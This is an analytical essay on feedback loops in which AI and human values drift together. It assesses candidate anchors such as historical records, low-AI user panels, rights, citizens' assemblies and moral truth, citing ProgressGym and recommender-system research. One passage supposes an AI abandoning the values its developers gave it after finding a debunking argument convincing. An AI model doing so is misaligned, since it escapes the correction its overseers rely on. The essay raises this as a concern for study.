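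An anchor adds the term r(R − h) to the first equation, which moves people's values a fraction r of the way towards an outside point R at each step. With r at 0.05, people and AI both settle around R, and the same random events push people only about 0.03 away from it, however long the process runs. The AI doesn't need its own anchor because it follows the people. But if R is wrong by 0.2, people and AI will both end up wrong by the same amount.

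An anchor and a developer that imposes its own values are indistinguishable in the equations. A company that permanently pulled its AI towards a fixed point would also stop the drift, and everyone's values would move to that point.

R also has to stay fixed. In the basic model of Tomašev and colleagues, the environment serves as R, but in their extension, institutions follow public opinion, so people change the environment too. Suppose people and institutions each move 5% of the way towards the other at every step, and no other force acts on the institutions. About 43% of each random shift then becomes permanent instead of 75%, so the drift is slower but still has no limit.

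### Four questions to ask of an anchor

A good anchor would lie outside the loop and be measurable. It also matters who controls it and whether it would stop moral progress by holding people to values they have good reason to abandon.

| Candidate | Outside the loop? | Measurable? | Who controls it? | Does it freeze moral progress? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and felt consequences | Mostly | Facts often, feelings roughly | Nobody, but AI can filter what people hear | No |
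| Records from before AI | Yes, if nobody alters them | In part | Archives and those who interpret them | Yes, as a target |
| Estimates of values without AI | Only if the data are | Indirectly | Usually the company that has the data | In part |
| People who use little AI | Less each year | Yes, by survey | Whoever chooses the group | Yes, as a target |
| Rights and hard limits | The text is, but not its interpretation | Clear violations are | Legislatures, courts and developers | On the subjects they cover |
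| Deliberative assemblies | In part | Yes, by vote | Whoever sets the agenda | No |
| Idealized reflection | No, it starts from current values | No | Whoever defines the ideal | No |
| Moral truth | Yes, if it exists | No agreed method | Nobody | No |

### Facts and felt consequences

Facts that don't depend on what people or AI systems believe are the strongest candidate for an anchor. A bridge can collapse even if a chatbot has convinced a whole town that it is safe. But such facts correct people's views only if people give them enough weight compared with one another's opinions, as the lock-in theorem showed. They also can't settle some disputes, since two people can agree about everything that happens to a caged hen and still disagree about whether it matters.

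Direct experience can change what matters to someone. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that some experiences change people in ways they couldn't have known beforehand, and add that an AI assistant mostly has no access to such experiences. A new mother's exhaustion and attachment to her child don't come from a chatbot, so they can correct what it led her to expect. But she may ask the chatbot what her exhaustion means. If it tells her she is failing, she will learn something different from the experience than if it tells her most parents feel this way.

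### Records from before AI

Old books, court records and surveys can't change in response to a chatbot, although people can come to read them differently. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) turned such records into a test for AI training methods. They collected 38 gigabytes of text, nearly all of it in English, written between 1221 and 2022. They trained a small and a large version of Meta's Llama 3 on each century's texts, which gave them 18 models to stand in for the people of nine centuries. They used a questionnaire with 5,104 items to measure each model on 19 dimensions, such as loyalty to one's group and avoiding deception.

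One test, PG-Coevolve, simulates a population that an AI influences over successive centuries. In each century, the AI learns from people's answers. The population then learns from both the AI and the next century's historical model, which represents ordinary moral change. The population scores higher the more closely its values match those of later centuries, so an AI that slowed moral change would lower the score.

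The results so far provide little evidence about which method works. With one training method, retraining the AI on each century's values scored 36.7. Training it on a forecast that allowed change to speed up or slow down scored 39.0, but a simpler straight-line forecast did no better than retraining. With the other method, retraining scored 38.6, and training on either forecast damaged the AI so badly that it could no longer follow instructions. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory.

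PG-Coevolve also leaves out the part of the loop that gives rise to circular drift, in which the AI learns from people it has already influenced. In the printed procedure, the AI learns only from the historical models, not from the simulated people it influences.

The project shows how hard it is to keep a historical record free of AI. Qiu and colleagues used a modern language model, Mistral 7B, to clean up the old texts, and their sample from 1491 reads like modern English. When they asked the 13th-century model how God relates to the king, the reply was that in many monarchies "the King is often considered to be appointed by God". That sounds more like a modern textbook than a medieval subject describing his own king. The model was built on Llama 3, which was trained on modern text before any medieval writing, and the researchers acknowledge that their models reflect historical values only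 to a limited extent.

The scoring also treats later values as better. A German version covering 1928 to 1938 in yearly steps would have rewarded growing hostility to Jews, although Qiu and colleagues describe their approach as value-neutral.

Old records are more useful for comparison than as a target for AI values. They can show that a consensus is only ten years old, and they preserve arguments that people have forgotten. An AI that had to match the values of 1491, or of 2021, would also repeat that year's mistakes.

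### What people would have valued without the AI

Qiu and colleagues suggest that an AI could follow forecasts instead of current opinion. They argue that this would avoid lock-in because the forecasts predict what people would have valued without the AI's intervention. The forecasts do so only while they rest on data from before the AI had any influence. If support for a policy rises from 40% to 44%, and the AI caused two of those four points, a straight-line forecast puts the next figure at 48%. Without the AI, support would have risen to 42% and the forecast would have been 44%, so the AI's two-point effect on support has become a four-point effect on the forecast.

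Research on recommender systems offers a more direct method. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) train a model on records of what users saw and chose. They use it to predict, before a company releases a new recommender, how that recommender would change users' preferences. They then compare this prediction with "natural preference shifts", which are ideally the changes that would occur if users could see and consider everything available. No such users exist, so they approximate these shifts with a recommender that picks items at random.

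Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. A recommender that maximized long-term engagement scored 7.49 on engagement, but its picks would have scored −1.09 with the same users if their preferences had developed naturally. When they also rewarded the recommender for picks that suited users' initial and natural preferences, the score under natural preferences rose to 4.57 and engagement fell to 5.28.

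Carroll and colleagues knew the true scores only because they had programmed the users. When they estimated preferences from users' choices, as a company would have to, they scored the first recommender's picks at 2.05 instead of the true −1.09. The estimates still ranked the two recommenders correctly, but a company that looked only at the first might have concluded it was harmless. The researchers also assumed they knew how preferences lead to choices, which they would have to guess with real people.

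A chatbot has no obvious equivalent of the random recommender, because nobody would keep using one that gave random answers. People who use little AI are a more practical comparison, but they aren't a random sample and may be older, poorer or more religious than heavy users. Researchers can partly correct for this by comparing how much each group's values change over time, rather than the values themselves.

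People who avoid AI still talk to people who use it, so comparing the two groups can understate AI's effect on values. Suppose that over five years, support for some value rises by 8 points among heavy users and by 2 points among people who use little AI, a difference of 6 points. If people who use little AI pick up a third of the effect from others, AI raised support by 9 points among heavy users and 3 among the rest. Without AI, support would have fallen by a point in both groups.

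Comparing the values of people who use AI with those of people who don't becomes less reliable as more people use AI. Researchers could preserve the comparison for a while by paying a randomly selected panel to avoid chatbots for a year, then recruiting a new panel. Each panel's values would help measure AI's influence, but they wouldn't be better just because AI had influenced them less.

### Rights and assemblies

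Unlike the other candidates, rights set limits instead of drawing people towards a point. In the two-equation model, a limit would let values drift freely until they reached it. A ban on torture, for example, rules out one outcome and leaves people free to disagree about how to punish theft.

The wording of a right can stay outside the loop even as AI influences the people who interpret it. After years of consulting an assistant, judges may come to understand "privacy" as the assistant does. Developers can also remove references to rights from their own documents, as Anthropic did when it dropped the term "human rights" from its constitution.

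A hard limit preserves whatever it covers, whether good or bad. Germany's 1949 constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish the protection of human dignity. Until 1808, the US Constitution barred Congress from banning the import of slaves and barred any amendment to that clause. Hard limits are therefore safest when they are few and cover acts that people with very different outlooks condemn.

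A deliberative assembly brings together ordinary citizens, usually chosen at random, to hear evidence and discuss a question over several days or weekends. An assembly in Ireland spent five weekends on abortion in 2016 and 2017. Of the members who voted, 64% supported allowing it regardless of the reason. In a 2018 referendum, 66% of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. The similar results suggest that the assembly hadn't become detached from the public, though they don't prove that either group was right.

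Members of a citizens' assembly arrive with values the loop has already shaped, but they spend a few weekends hearing from witnesses and from people unlike themselves. Organizers could keep chatbots out of the room and have people write the briefing materials. An assembly gives members more time to consider evidence and arguments, though it isn't an anchor in itself. The outcome depends heavily on who picks the witnesses and writes the question.

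### Reflection and moral truth

Moral truth would be the ideal anchor if people could find it, because no company could control it and following it could only improve people's values. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines a reason to doubt that people can find it.

In an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce, someone believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that the belief came from a pill designed to produce it. The belief could still be true, but the believer no longer has a good reason to hold it. Evolutionary debunking arguments compare natural selection to this pill, because selection favored values that helped people's ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not those values were true. Some apply only to particular values, such as the wish for retribution or a preference for one's own species, and others apply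 to morality as a whole.

Critics reply that the argument would also undermine people's other beliefs, since evolution shaped those too. Dale and Saad call the arguments extremely controversial and don't claim that they succeed, but point out that even a moderately convincing one should make developers less confident in whatever moral view they give an AI.

Idealized reflection, including coherent extrapolated volition, has the same problem. If evolution biased people's starting values, thinking for longer may only make the bias more consistent. Some philosophers hold that moral facts are whatever people would settle on after reflecting with full information. Dale and Saad argue that evolution would still matter on that view, because people could drop a value after learning where it came from.

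People could use the same kind of argument against values that came from AI. A woman who learns that she got her view of privacy from an assistant trained on user ratings has reason to reconsider it, because that training favors answers people like. But her earlier view also had a source, perhaps her parents or a newspaper trying to keep its readers. The argument therefore gives her a reason to examine both views, but not to return to the older one.

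Dale and Saad also worry that an AI might find a debunking argument, one that casts doubt on a value by explaining its origin, convincing and abandon the values its developers gave it. An AI trained to consider where values come from might distrust its own training for the same reason. Dale and Saad recommend that AI systems err towards changing their values too little, and that people stay able to correct the systems.

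One proposal is a parliament of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which could act only when most or all members agreed. A toy version uses three copies of GPT-4, each trained further to respond like a person with a different outlook. The copies might still make the same mistake because they all start from the same model. Using models from different companies would help only so far, since most have similar leanings on everyday requests. Such a parliament could slow harmful changes, but it would have no independent way to identify them.

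### Whether values need an anchor at all

People have never agreed on an external standard for values, yet they have abolished slavery in law almost everywhere and given women the vote. Someone might conclude that values don't need an anchor as long as they stay coherent, society stays diverse and people can reverse course.

*Constructive Alignment* is close to this view, since most of its conditions concern how values change rather than which values people end up with. It draws on the philosopher John Dewey, who thought that people form provisional goals as they act and adjust them in response to outcomes, rather than choosing them in advance. Kanwal and Tran also point out that schools and democratic institutions deliberately encourage values such as fairness and tolerance. Influence on values is therefore unavoidable, with or without AI, and is not in itself a defect.

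This is right about how people make moral progress, since abolitionists didn't need a proven theory of ethics. But Dewey's goals change in response to outcomes, and outcomes are at least partly outside the loop. In the past, societies also suffered for some bad ideas through famine, disease and war, however popular those ideas were. These anchors were harsh and unreliable, and slavery lasted for thousands of years despite them, but culture did not drift entirely freely.

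Coherence alone is not enough to anchor values, since people and AI in the two-equation model agree almost perfectly while they drift. Diversity helps more. If 100 communities each had their own AI and their own random events, each community would typically drift by 0.75 over 10,000 steps, but their average would drift by only 0.075. Each could also see that others had ended up with different values. If the random shifts instead came from a single AI that all of them used, the communities would move together, so their average would drift as far as any one of them, and none could notice the drift by comparing itself with the others.

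AI may also speed up the loop. A hundred steps of value change would take about 2,500 years at one step per generation, but only about eight years at one step per month. The faster loop wouldn't necessarily drift further in a century, because monthly steps may be much smaller, though nobody has measured them. But when values change within eight years, people can't see how children raised with the new values turn out before the values change again.

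Like anchors, the ability to reverse course is valuable because it lets people act on what they learn. But it does little for people who have no reason to think anything has gone wrong. A society would be more likely to notice a problem if it kept its old records, some communities with different habits, and honest reports of outcomes. Someone who argues that diversity and reversibility are enough may therefore be relying on several weak anchors without calling them that.

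### Freezing too early or drifting too far

An anchor in the wrong place can do more harm than drift, at least for a while. Suppose people and AI start with the right values and someone anchors them to a point that is wrong by 0.2. With the earlier settings, they move half that distance in about 20 steps. Without an anchor, random drift would typically take about 700 steps to move them 0.2 away from the right values. After that, the unanchored pair would usually be further from the right values than the anchored pair, and its distance would keep growing.

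Dale and Saad would rather risk too little change. They compare civilization to a child with a long life ahead, who most needs to avoid mistakes that would destroy their whole future. Smaller mistakes matter less if the child eventually overcomes them. This is a good argument for caution as long as people can still make the delayed changes later, but it is little comfort to those who live through the delay, such as the interracial couples in the earlier example.

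People can reduce both risks by combining anchors and revising them periodically. Combining helps most when the anchors have different faults. Records from before AI and people who use little AI both tend to be biased toward the past, so agreement between them adds less than it seems to. Evidence about outcomes doesn't have this bias.

For example, surveys might find that people had become much more willing to let an AI choose their medical treatment. Answers from before 2022 would show how large the change was, and a comparison with people who use little AI would show roughly how much of it AI had caused. Neither would show whether the change was good. Records of deaths, complications and patients' regrets would be better evidence for judging that, and an assembly could weigh them against patients' loss of control over their own care. A right to refuse treatment and to see a human doctor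 would protect patients who disagreed, even if the assembly made the wrong decision.

Someone would also have to make developers act on the assembly's decision, because OpenAI and Anthropic have so far made the final decisions themselves when they consulted the public.
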